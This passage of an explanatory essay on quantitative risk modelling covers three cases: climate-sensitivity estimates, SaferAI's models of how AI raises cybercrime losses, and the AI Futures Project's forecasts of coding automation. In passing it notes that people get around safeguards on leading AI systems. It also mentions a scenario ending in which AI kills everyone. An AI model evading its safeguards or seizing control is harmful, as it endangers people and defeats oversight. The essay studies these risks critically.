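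The main calculation used a prior that treats all values of λ as equally likely. This makes sensitivities between 10 and 20 °C only a fifth as probable as those between 2 and 4 °C, because they span a much narrower range of λ. A prior that treats all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally likely makes the higher band five times as probable as the lower one. Both priors seem neutral, but the choice between them affects the estimate for high sensitivities, which matter most for risk and which the evidence constrains least. Switching from the first prior to the second raises the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C from 7% to as much as 18%.

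Changing the prior alone raises the top of the 90% range by 1.0 °C, and dropping the process evidence alone raises it by 0.5 °C. Doing both raises it by 2.2 °C, more than the sum of the two separate effects. The team excluded this case from its plausible range of 2.3 to 4.5 °C because it considered discarding so much physics too extreme. That seems right, but it means the stated robustness depends partly on a judgement about which tests to count.

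### Testing for dependence

If the same mistake affected two lines of evidence, multiplying their likelihoods would count it twice. Sherwood and colleagues therefore looked for errors the lines might share, and some of these errors would largely cancel. For example, if carbon dioxide traps more heat than expected, the historical estimate of sensitivity is too high but the ice-age estimate is too low.

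The pattern effect was the exception, because both the historical correction and the process evidence assume that the oceans will warm fairly evenly in the long run, as models predict. If the uneven Pacific warming is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both estimates are too high. To test this, the team supposed that half the variance in the pattern correction came from this shared source. The 90% range from these two lines of evidence alone widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C, because each had larger errors of its own. The test is reassuring only if the assumed half is about right. It also allows for error in both directions, although the concern is that both estimates are too high.

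Removing a whole line of evidence is a cruder test, but it works without knowing the source of the shared error. Without the historical record, the bottom of the 66% range falls only to 2.3 °C, so the case against very low values doesn't depend on the historical pattern correction.

### Who reviews the IPCC's estimate

The IPCC adopted a similar range in 2021. Sherwood and colleagues report that the spread of sensitivities among climate models had grown from 2.1–4.7 °C in the previous generation to 1.8–5.6 °C in the newest, but the IPCC had stopped using that spread as its main guide.

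Under the IPCC's procedures, governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the leadership of each working group selects authors from the nominees. Outside experts review the first draft of a report, and both experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to the comments, and separate review editors check that they have properly considered the substantive ones. Governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors present to keep it consistent with the chapters, and accept the full report without negotiating its wording. The authors therefore decide the scientific content, expert reviewers can criticise it but not block it, and governments influence what the summary emphasises.

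These layers of review were not fully independent of the 2020 assessment. Piers Forster, Kyle Armour, Thorsten Mauritsen and Masahiro Watanabe helped write both the assessment and the IPCC chapter on climate sensitivity, which had 12 authors. As with the earthquake panels, few people have the necessary expertise, but this overlap makes the IPCC's agreement weaker support for the 2020 result than an independent calculation would be.

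### Lewis's reanalysis

Nicholas Lewis (not the Harold Lewis who led the reactor review) published such a calculation in 2022. He kept nearly all of the team's equations but changed the prior, the way likelihoods were calculated and many inputs. His median was 2.16 °C, and his 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C barely overlaps the 2020 one.

Sherwood and Forest replied that the supposed errors were differences of opinion with little effect on the result. They attributed the lower estimate to selective use of evidence, above all Lewis's rejection of a large pattern effect and his smaller estimate of aerosol cooling. Lewis (2025), in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*, answered with a breakdown of his changes:

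| Change, added in this order | Median afterwards |
|---|---|
| New prior and corrected likelihoods | 3.23 °C |
| Carbon dioxide's heating effect, and conversion to equilibrium | 2.82 °C |
| Historical temperatures and other heating effects | 2.64 °C |
| Ice-age evidence | 2.51 °C |
| Warm-period evidence | 2.36 °C |
| Cloud and other feedbacks | 2.19 °C |
| Aerosols and pattern effect | 2.16 °C |

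Sherwood and Forest attributed Lewis's lower estimate mainly to two changes, but these account for only 0.03 °C when all the changes are applied in this order. Restoring only the pattern effect to its 2020 value raises his final median by 0.05 °C. Their explanation was therefore mostly wrong, though that doesn't make his estimate right.

Some of the problems Lewis found were real errors. A coding mistake had made one uncertainty ten times too small, but it affected evidence that the main result didn't use. Lewis quotes Sherwood in his *Final response to the Editor* (2025) as conceding that the 2020 sampling method was probably not optimal. Correcting the likelihoods and changing the prior raised the estimate slightly, so the lower result came entirely from the revised inputs.

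The second row produced the largest reduction, much of which depends on how sensitivity is calculated. The 2020 team defined sensitivity by plotting a simulated planet's heat imbalance against its warming for 150 years and extending a straight line to the point of balance. In most models the relationship is curved, so the straight line starts below carbon dioxide's actual heating effect. Lewis argues that anyone who takes λ from the line's slope must also use its starting point, which is about 14% lower than the actual effect. With λ at 1.30, this change and a slightly updated figure for carbon dioxide's heating effect reduce the sensitivity from 3.1 to 2.6 °C.

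Sherwood objected that Lewis's adjustment created an inconsistency, because the team had effectively based both quantities on equilibrium responses. Lewis's arithmetic is consistent with the team's published definition. But the bend comes largely from the shift in Pacific warming that models predict, and Lewis argues elsewhere that this shift may be unrealistic. If it is, most of his 14% adjustment disappears, although other parts of the estimate would probably fall.

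Sherwood complained more generally that Lewis adopted the IPCC's newer values when they lowered the estimate but not when they raised it. All six groups of input changes in the table lowered it. If each group had been equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. Lewis replies that what matters is whether each revision was an improvement. Several of the revisions do use newer data, but the pattern is still a reason to have someone with no stake in either result choose the inputs before seeing how they affect the estimate.

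The exchange also shows a benefit of open review. The journal let Sherwood comment publicly on Lewis's manuscript, and he asked how much each change had contributed. Lewis added the breakdown in response, and it undermined Sherwood's earlier explanation.

### Newer evidence

The 2020 team had applied no pattern correction to past climates because it lacked reliable maps of their temperatures. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, supplied a correction for the ice age. They reused the team's method and code, changed the feedback correction for that period and found a lower sensitivity. The pattern effect therefore lowers the ice-age estimate, although it raised the historical one. They also ran the calculation with an ice age 6 °C colder than today instead of 5 °C, to reflect later evidence. The result matters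 most for the upper end of the range, which ice-age evidence had constrained most strongly.

*Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, a later study of clouds, made a similarly limited change. It replaced the estimate of how clouds' reflectivity changes with warming and left the other feedbacks and the evidence from the historical record and past climates unchanged. This is a parameter update, and anyone who disputes the new estimate can see how it affected the result. Lewis made many changes at once, and separating their effects took another paper.

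Marvel and Webb count the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it sheds, among the evidence on λ. But Sherwood and Forest argue that measuring today's imbalance more precisely would make very little difference, because scientists already know it well and the hard part is inferring sensitivity from it. They expect a better understanding of aerosols, clouds and the Pacific to help more. If warming in the eastern Pacific starts to catch up as models predict, that will support the pattern correction. If it keeps lagging, the case for a lower sensitivity will strengthen, though slow ocean changes or an unrecognised effect of aerosols could also explain the delay.

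## Models of harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Sherwood's team could test climate sensitivity against thermometers, satellites and traces of past ice ages. Researchers estimating how much harm AI adds to cybercrime have much less evidence, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk group SaferAI, built nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). They estimated the yearly losses in each model without AI, with the AI systems of October 2025, and with hypothetical stronger systems.

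### Nine scenarios, and one worked through without AI

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs with budgets of about $1,000 to the leading cyber units of the most capable states. The team left out combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare or nearly identical to others. It also left out those in which it expected AI to make little difference, so the nine scenarios are not a representative sample of cybercrime.

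The yearly loss in a scenario is the product of four factors:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In one published scenario, groups of about ten experienced criminals break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in software exposed to the internet. They steal the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. To estimate the number of groups, the team assumed that 700 crews rent ransomware from larger gangs and that about 200 of them are such groups. It then multiplied the 200 by the shares that attack firms of this size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40%), and break in this way (29%), which left about ten groups, with a 90% range of 1 to 40. The 700 is a guess about the crews of eight gangs, although the team's sources suggested that about 80 gangs were active.

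An attack has to succeed at nine steps. The team put the chance of getting in at 60%, of running malicious code at 50%, of gaining wider privileges at 70%, of spreading through the network at 65% and of disabling the victim's files at 80%. Four easier steps bring the product down to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about 650,000 dollars in recovery and, since only about 30% of victims pay, an average of 165,000 in ransom. Rounding the total to 0.8 million gives:

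10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × 0.8 million dollars = 102 million dollars a year

The team published its reasoning, so a reader can check the figure of 200 attempts. It comes from three estimates: 150 from the hours such a group could work, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated. The team calculated the last two by dividing a number of successes by a 10% success rate, but the finished model uses 6.4%. At that rate, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the team's range, 500. The team could resolve this inconsistency without new evidence, and doing so would raise the estimated loss if it gave those two estimates as much weight as before.

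The team compared its result with one outside figure, the 813 million dollars in ransoms reported worldwide for 2024. The ten groups would collect about 20 million dollars a year in ransoms. If every ransomware criminal earned as much per head, the worldwide total would be about 600 million. This suggests the estimate is on roughly the right scale, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated loss.

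### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

The model accounts for AI through benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. The team used Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that outsiders reported for rewards. It assigned one benchmark to each factor, then asked what the factor's value would be if criminals had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

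There are no data to answer that question, so the team used the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Making the first estimates alone makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway the others. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each combination of factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After an online discussion, they revised their estimates privately.

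With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, a single scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert. The nine experts therefore covered only the ransomware scenario described above. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and an expert in network defence. The team also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with the human experts' estimates.

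The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help criminals less, although the prompt specified that it could solve the easier tasks too.

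The human estimates are not a reliable benchmark either. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's should normally give a wider range, but the correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Another expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI, and may have overlooked the baseline.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) raises the further concern that simulated experts' estimates may be circular, because the estimator and the systems under assessment share the same basic design. (This is Krystal Jackson, not the Jackson of the stroke model.) In this case, they were the same model for one benchmark, Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the score that represented current AI, and then estimated how much AI with that score would help criminals.

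### Sampling the network

The team combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows show which other quantities its probabilities depend on. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to the yearly loss. After an analyst sets the scores, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Using the same expert for every factor keeps a pessimist's high estimates from being mixed with other experts' lower ones. The computer repeats these steps 100,000 times to produce a distribution of possible losses.

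Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their parameters as independent, even though an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. This assumption can cause large errors. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and an AI system is equally likely to give criminals a 90% chance at every step or a 30% chance at every step. The average chance at each step is 60%, and multiplying nine of these averages gives a 1% chance of completing the attack. The correct figure is 19%, nearly all of it from the 90% case. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by tying the steps to shared benchmark scores and asking for each step's probability given that the previous step succeeded, but the scores explain only part of what the steps have in common.

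### What happens when the score rises

The table shows how the ransomware scenario changes as the benchmark scores rise and everything else stays fixed, including the victims' defences and the criminals' access to AI. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts. The first four rows use the most likely values, and the fifth multiplies them in the same way as the baseline calculation.

| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest selected tasks |
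|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | 0.8 million dollars | 0.9 million dollars | 0.95 million dollars |
| Yearly loss, by multiplication | 102 million dollars | about 260 million dollars | about 590 million dollars |
| Yearly loss, 90% range from sampling | – | 9 million to 1.7 billion dollars | 30 million to 2.9 billion dollars |

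The multiplied totals are only a rough guide, because the most likely value of a product is generally not the product of the most likely values. Sampling gives a most likely loss of 103 million dollars with the AI of October 2025, and 196 million with the hardest tasks solved. The baseline of 102 million is a multiplied total, so it is comparable to the multiplied total of 260 million for the October 2025 AI. Comparing it with the sampled 103 million could wrongly suggest that AI had made no difference.

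The ranges matter more than any of these totals. With AI as it was in October 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, and the baseline is well within that range.

The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated average loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It lowered the estimate for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware attacks on large firms. If AI could solve the hardest tasks, the estimates would be much higher still overall.

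The two falls may be partly an artefact. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker, which is plausible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, and this alone can lower an average. For quantities, the model adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides by six to get the average. If the number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If the simulated experts then put the most likely number at 11, with limits of 8 and 14, the average falls to 11 even though the most likely number has risen.

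No single factor drove the increase in every scenario, and Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree. They measured how far the distribution of losses shifts when one factor becomes known, a method related to variance-based sensitivity analysis. In the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, the probability of success had the widest range, from 0.4% to 15%, because it is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of nine uncertain steps. The number of groups had the next widest range, from 4 to 58. Human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder.

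### The weakest link

That analysis cannot show how much of the uncertainty comes from the step between a benchmark score and real-world crime, because every factor includes that step. That step is probably the weakest part of the model. The first problem is how the team converted a score into a level of ability. On BountyBench, the best system for which the team had results had solved five of the 47 tasks, those the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The model therefore counts twelve tasks that the system had not solved and leaves out three harder ones that it had.

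The human estimates covered fewer tasks, so for these the team looked for the hardest task among the first 14 that the experts had considered. It chose one that it ranks 13th in one passage and 16th in its list of selected tasks. If 16th is correct, the team should have chosen the task ranked 3rd under its own rule. The experts generally thought that AI limited to the easier tasks would hardly help criminals break in, so the human estimate for current AI may be too high. Like the attempts figure, this needs a correction rather than a revision.

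The benchmarks also fit some factors poorly. Neither one tests social engineering (tricking people), yet current AI raised the loss most in the phishing scenario. The simulated experts attributed this rise to AI's ability to write personalised emails and research its targets. They presumably drew on general knowledge of AI, since a score for finding software flaws contains no information about those abilities. The team used Cybench for ransom negotiations and acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal. Its human experts disagreed about whether a system strong at coding would negotiate any better.

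Even a perfect measure of technical skill would leave much of the risk uncertain. Some experts thought AI could greatly increase the number of attacks by automating the slowest technical work. Others replied that new criminals also need a reputation and contacts, and that groups may avoid extra attacks for fear of drawing attention. Controlled trials that compare people's success with and without AI would provide the most direct evidence. Murray and colleagues agree, but point out that such trials are expensive, impossible for some attackers, and limited to existing AI systems.

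### Which numbers to update, and which parts to rebuild

At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants welcomed more realistic evaluations, such as the cyber ranges of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a system must carry out a multi-step attack. Modelers could use the results to update the probability of success directly, because completed attacks already reflect any dependence between the steps. The results would provide little information about how many criminals there are, how often they attack or how much victims lose. Testers would also have to consider whether the range is as well defended as a real firm, and whether an AI system working alone is a reasonable substitute for criminals using one.

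Reports of actual misuse provide evidence about other parameters. Murray and colleagues assume in their models that criminals can use all of an AI system's capabilities. They defend this by citing reports that people can still get around the safeguards on leading systems, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. As an invented example, if only half the attackers in the ransomware scenario could get unrestricted access, the multiplied loss with the AI of October 2025 would fall from about 260 million dollars to about 180 million.

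As more criminals adopt AI, new crime statistics on the number of attackers and attempts will already include its effects. A team that used these figures in the baseline and then added the estimated effect of AI would count that effect twice. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become steadily scarcer, and note that the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether AI was involved. It may be safer to freeze the baseline and compare new figures with the model's estimates for AI-assisted crime.

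A benchmark is saturated once an AI system solves its hardest task. The system's score cannot rise any further, so the risk model estimates the same loss for that system as for a much stronger successor. Murray and colleagues selected only unsaturated benchmarks, so by their own rule they would have to replace one that became saturated. Replacing a benchmark is a limited structural revision. Experts need to make new estimates for the new tasks, but the scenarios, the baseline and the four factors can stay.

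The models also have more fundamental gaps. They estimate how AI multiplies existing crime, which fails for attacks that nobody has yet attempted. If no amateurs now sabotage industrial plants, their baseline number is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. The models also hold defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which presents another model of AI-enabled cyber harm, makes the same simplification and acknowledges that it biases the result. It estimates gross harm, before subtracting any harm that AI helps defenders prevent.

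Jackson and colleagues describe two ways to account for how attackers and defenders adapt to each other. A team can build these adaptations into the model, which adds many more uncertain parameters, or keep the model simple and revise it often. Frequent revision seems more realistic while the data are so poor, but the workshop's participants doubted that the field had enough resources for it.

### Reviewers, and the charge of false precision

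Jackson's paper appeared in September 2026, and its co-authors include Murray and two other members of his team. It describes the cyber models as of December 2025, when their main indicators were Cybench and BountyBench. It lists validation and updating among the least developed parts of the field.

The original models received little review compared with the earthquake panels. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list of scenarios. One expert reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted their changes. One expert also checked all the simulated experts' estimates for implausible values. Other outside reviewers gave advice, which the team notes does not imply endorsement. The team also recognises that reviewers given a finished model may stay too close to its numbers, and suggests having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them. That would cost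 more, but the comparisons between teams that Rae and colleagues reviewed suggest it would reveal a good deal.

At the workshop, some participants doubted that complicated models were worthwhile with so little evidence. Detail can give what Jackson and colleagues call "a false sense of accuracy", while the result depends heavily on assumptions with little support. Murray and colleagues had accepted much of this in advance, calling their results illustrative and advising against using the exact numbers for decisions. They argue that a published number lets an expert find the exact point of disagreement, which a rating such as "significant" does not.

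This defence is convincing for the inputs, since the mismatch between success rates of 10% and 6.4% is visible only because the team wrote both down. It is less convincing for the totals. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope to be able to say, for example, with 90% confidence that yearly damage will exceed 1 billion dollars once a system reaches a certain score. For the ransomware scenario with October 2025 AI, the simulated estimates support 95% confidence only that the loss exceeds about 9 million dollars, less than a tenth of the baseline.

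The methodology paper also argues that numbers make a model easier to refute. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics showed none, its builders would know to review it. But the range for the ransomware scenario runs from less than a tenth of the baseline to 17 times it, so few outcomes would contradict the model. The statistics are also erratic. In one industry survey that the team used, the average ransom rose 2.6-fold in one year, and the typical ransom halved in the next. Single factors would be easier to test. Firms that investigate break-ins could record how often intruders fail at each step, and a year or two of records might show whether the 50% and 70% in the chain are roughly right.

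## The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will automate coding

The cyber models estimate how much harm criminals could do with AI of a given ability, but not when AI will reach that ability. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts such dates. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone. Several appendices contain the forecasts behind the story.

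These forecasts estimate when AI will automate coding but not how much harm would follow, so they are not complete risk models. The group treats the date as an input to risk because it expects AI that can automate coding to speed up research on stronger AI, leaving people less time to learn how to control such systems. If adequate safeguards would take three years to develop, a two-year forecast is much more alarming than a six-year one.

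### The forecast of April 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, used two methods.

The first method extends a trend in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were growing exponentially. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that people accuse it of relying too much on straight lines on graphs, but it considers such a line a good place to start. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months,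 with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland chose 10 years, partly to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. They then adjusted the resulting date for the time needed to make the system cheap and for the help that AI would give its developers.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach the top score, then added time for the skills that the job requires but the benchmark does not test.

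The two methods gave median dates of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete. Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing the story would have been annoying.

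### A curve that reaches infinity

For the first method, the forecasters divided most of their probability between two curves. In one, every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. In the other, which they called superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model that mainly criticized the superexponential curve.

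If the first doubling takes a time D, the second takes 0.9D, the third 0.81D and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

With D at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so it has no effect on that date. It does affect when the curve passes a finite requirement, but not by much. The time needed for n doublings is:

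10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The table applies this to the forecasters' two requirements, at about 167 working hours per month. It leaves out the help that AI gives its developers. The last two rows start from 15 nanoseconds, a value titotal took from a reader's experiment.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
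|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10.0 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45.8 | 17.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

On the second curve, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon, too short to do anything useful, would become a superhuman coder in under four years. When the reader ran the group's full simulation with this value, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

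The rate at which the doublings shorten matters far more than the starting horizon. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the time needed to get from 15 minutes to 10 years would rise from 37 months to 51. Halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes would add less than one month. Yet the first version of the model fixed the rate at exactly 10%, with no range around it and no data to support it. Most of the data that METR had collected could have been badly wrong without affecting this half of the forecast.

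A curve that gives an impossible value in the distant future can still be useful. As titotal acknowledged, the forecasters could defend theirs as an approximation for a few years, and their model stopped using it once AI reached the required horizon. They also had reasons to expect faster growth. The horizon METR measured had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with every 7 months since 2019. Someone who can manage a one-month project may also need few new skills to manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may be harder.

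These reasons support some acceleration, but not this particular curve. The recent trend could equally be a temporary burst or a move to a faster but constant rate. The argument about skills is plausible for people but weaker for AI systems, which learn from examples, because long projects provide far fewer examples than short tasks.

When companies shorten the delay between training a model and releasing it, a graph based on release dates makes progress look faster than it was. If a company finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only 18 months apart. The forecasters noted that companies had been shortening this delay, but they took it as a sign of accelerating progress when it was another point against their argument.

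### Lifland's reply and the unannounced update

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. The new version put a range around the 10% figure. Its median dates for the arrival of superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, and it gave a 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. According to a note on the AI Futures Project's forecast page, the changes lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly".

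According to titotal, this version appeared on the website on 8 June, after most of the critique was written. The group had not announced it. Lifland apologised for this and said that Kokotajlo had not yet reviewed the new version in depth. Readers were therefore still discussing medians of 2027 and 2028 that the model no longer gave, and titotal had spent weeks analysing code that the group had replaced. Most of the objections applied to both versions, but titotal could have concentrated on those if the group had published a dated list of changes.

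Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland withdrew the argument about release delays and agreed that a graph the group had posted on social media did not show a typical run of the model. He agreed that the group should explain more clearly that even its "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially once AI began helping its developers. He also agreed that the choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternatives less plausible.

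He argued that a forecast should include important factors that nobody can measure yet, and he preferred to estimate them by judgement than to leave them out. He had put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%. He said that someone who ruled it out but accepted the rest of his model would still give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He called the model the "least bad" one available and invited critics to build a better one.

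That last defence is weak, because the least bad forecast may still be too poor to rely on. In the discussion that followed, another critic suggested that if forecasters choose both the curve and its parameters by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland agreed that so many free parameters were a reason to distrust the model, but replied that building it had changed his own views and Kokotajlo's. There is some evidence for this. In February 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2027 to 2028, and he said at the time that the RE-Bench method was his main reason. The group uses AGI to mean AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all mental work.

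Lifland first replied that he did not expect the critique to change his median significantly, but he later edited the reply to say that it might. By July 2025 his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, which he attributed partly to corrections to the model.

### The replacement of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published at the end of 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model did. The group attributed a significant part of the change to its lower estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

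Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development matter because the effect builds on itself. In a hypothetical case where developers need another 40 months of progress at today's pace, they would finish in 20 months if AI doubled their average speed over that period, but in 32 if it made them only 25% faster. titotal also criticized the speed-up estimate in June. Lifland hadn't had time to look closely at that part of the critique, and replied that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. Six months later, the group named the speed-up as a major reason for its longer forecast.

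The replacement was a structural revision that used a single model to forecast both when coding would be automated and how fast AI would improve afterwards. It also changed the milestone from a superhuman coder to what the group calls an Automated Coder, which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The two milestones differ slightly, so comparing dates from the two models requires some caution.

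Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the new model's, and his median for AGI was 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after coding was automated, because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The model's output, each author's forecast and the story's 2027 date all differed, which made the next revision easy to misread.

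### How newspapers read the change

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its prediction. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on one in the Guardian, said that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, concluded that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any time in Donald Trump's second term.

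The AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which named the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. Some of the articles implied that the group had once been confident about 2027. Some compared the old forecast's mode (the single most likely year) with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median. Some also mistook a date on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the website used Lifland's inputs by default.

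A mode and a median can be years apart even for one person on one day. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances of arriving:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 8% | 48% |
| 2030 | 6% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46% | – |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is 2030. A newspaper that printed the mode one year and the median the next would report a three-year delay, although the forecast had not changed. Setting every input to its median gives a third figure, which can differ from the result of the full simulation, as in the stroke model.

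The forecasts had lengthened, but by less than the headlines suggested. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Marcus was right about the direction, but a median of 2030 does not rule out AGI before 2029, which has a 40% chance in the invented table.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It switched the website to Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. Readers were always likely to take a story with a year in its title as a prediction for that year.

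### METR's revisions and the update of April 2026

Within three months, the forecasts had shifted back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New data, revised measurements and changed judgement all contributed.

Using new results from recent AI systems, the forecasters now estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) also revised earlier measurements by using a new version of the test suite, so the values changed even for systems that had stayed the same. The forecasters' judgement changed too, including Kokotajlo's, who lowered his estimate of how far up METR's scale a system must get before it counts as an Automated Coder. Lowering that requirement shortens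 the forecast even if AI capabilities stay the same. It is probably not the main explanation for the shift, because Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's.

METR then revised its figures again. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a fix that reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. The effect of such a fix on a forecast depends on which measurements it changes. Suppose the horizon grew from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. At that rate, reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take another eight doublings, or about 32 months.

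A fix that lowers only recent measurements changes the forecast more than its size suggests, because it also makes the trend less steep. If the fix cuts every measurement by 20%, the trend is as steep as before, and making up the lost 20% adds 1.3 months. If it cuts only the latest measurement, from 8 hours to 6.4, the horizon's estimated doubling time rises to 4.5 months, and the forecast rises from 32 months to 37. About four of the five extra months come from the slower trend and the rest from the lower starting point.

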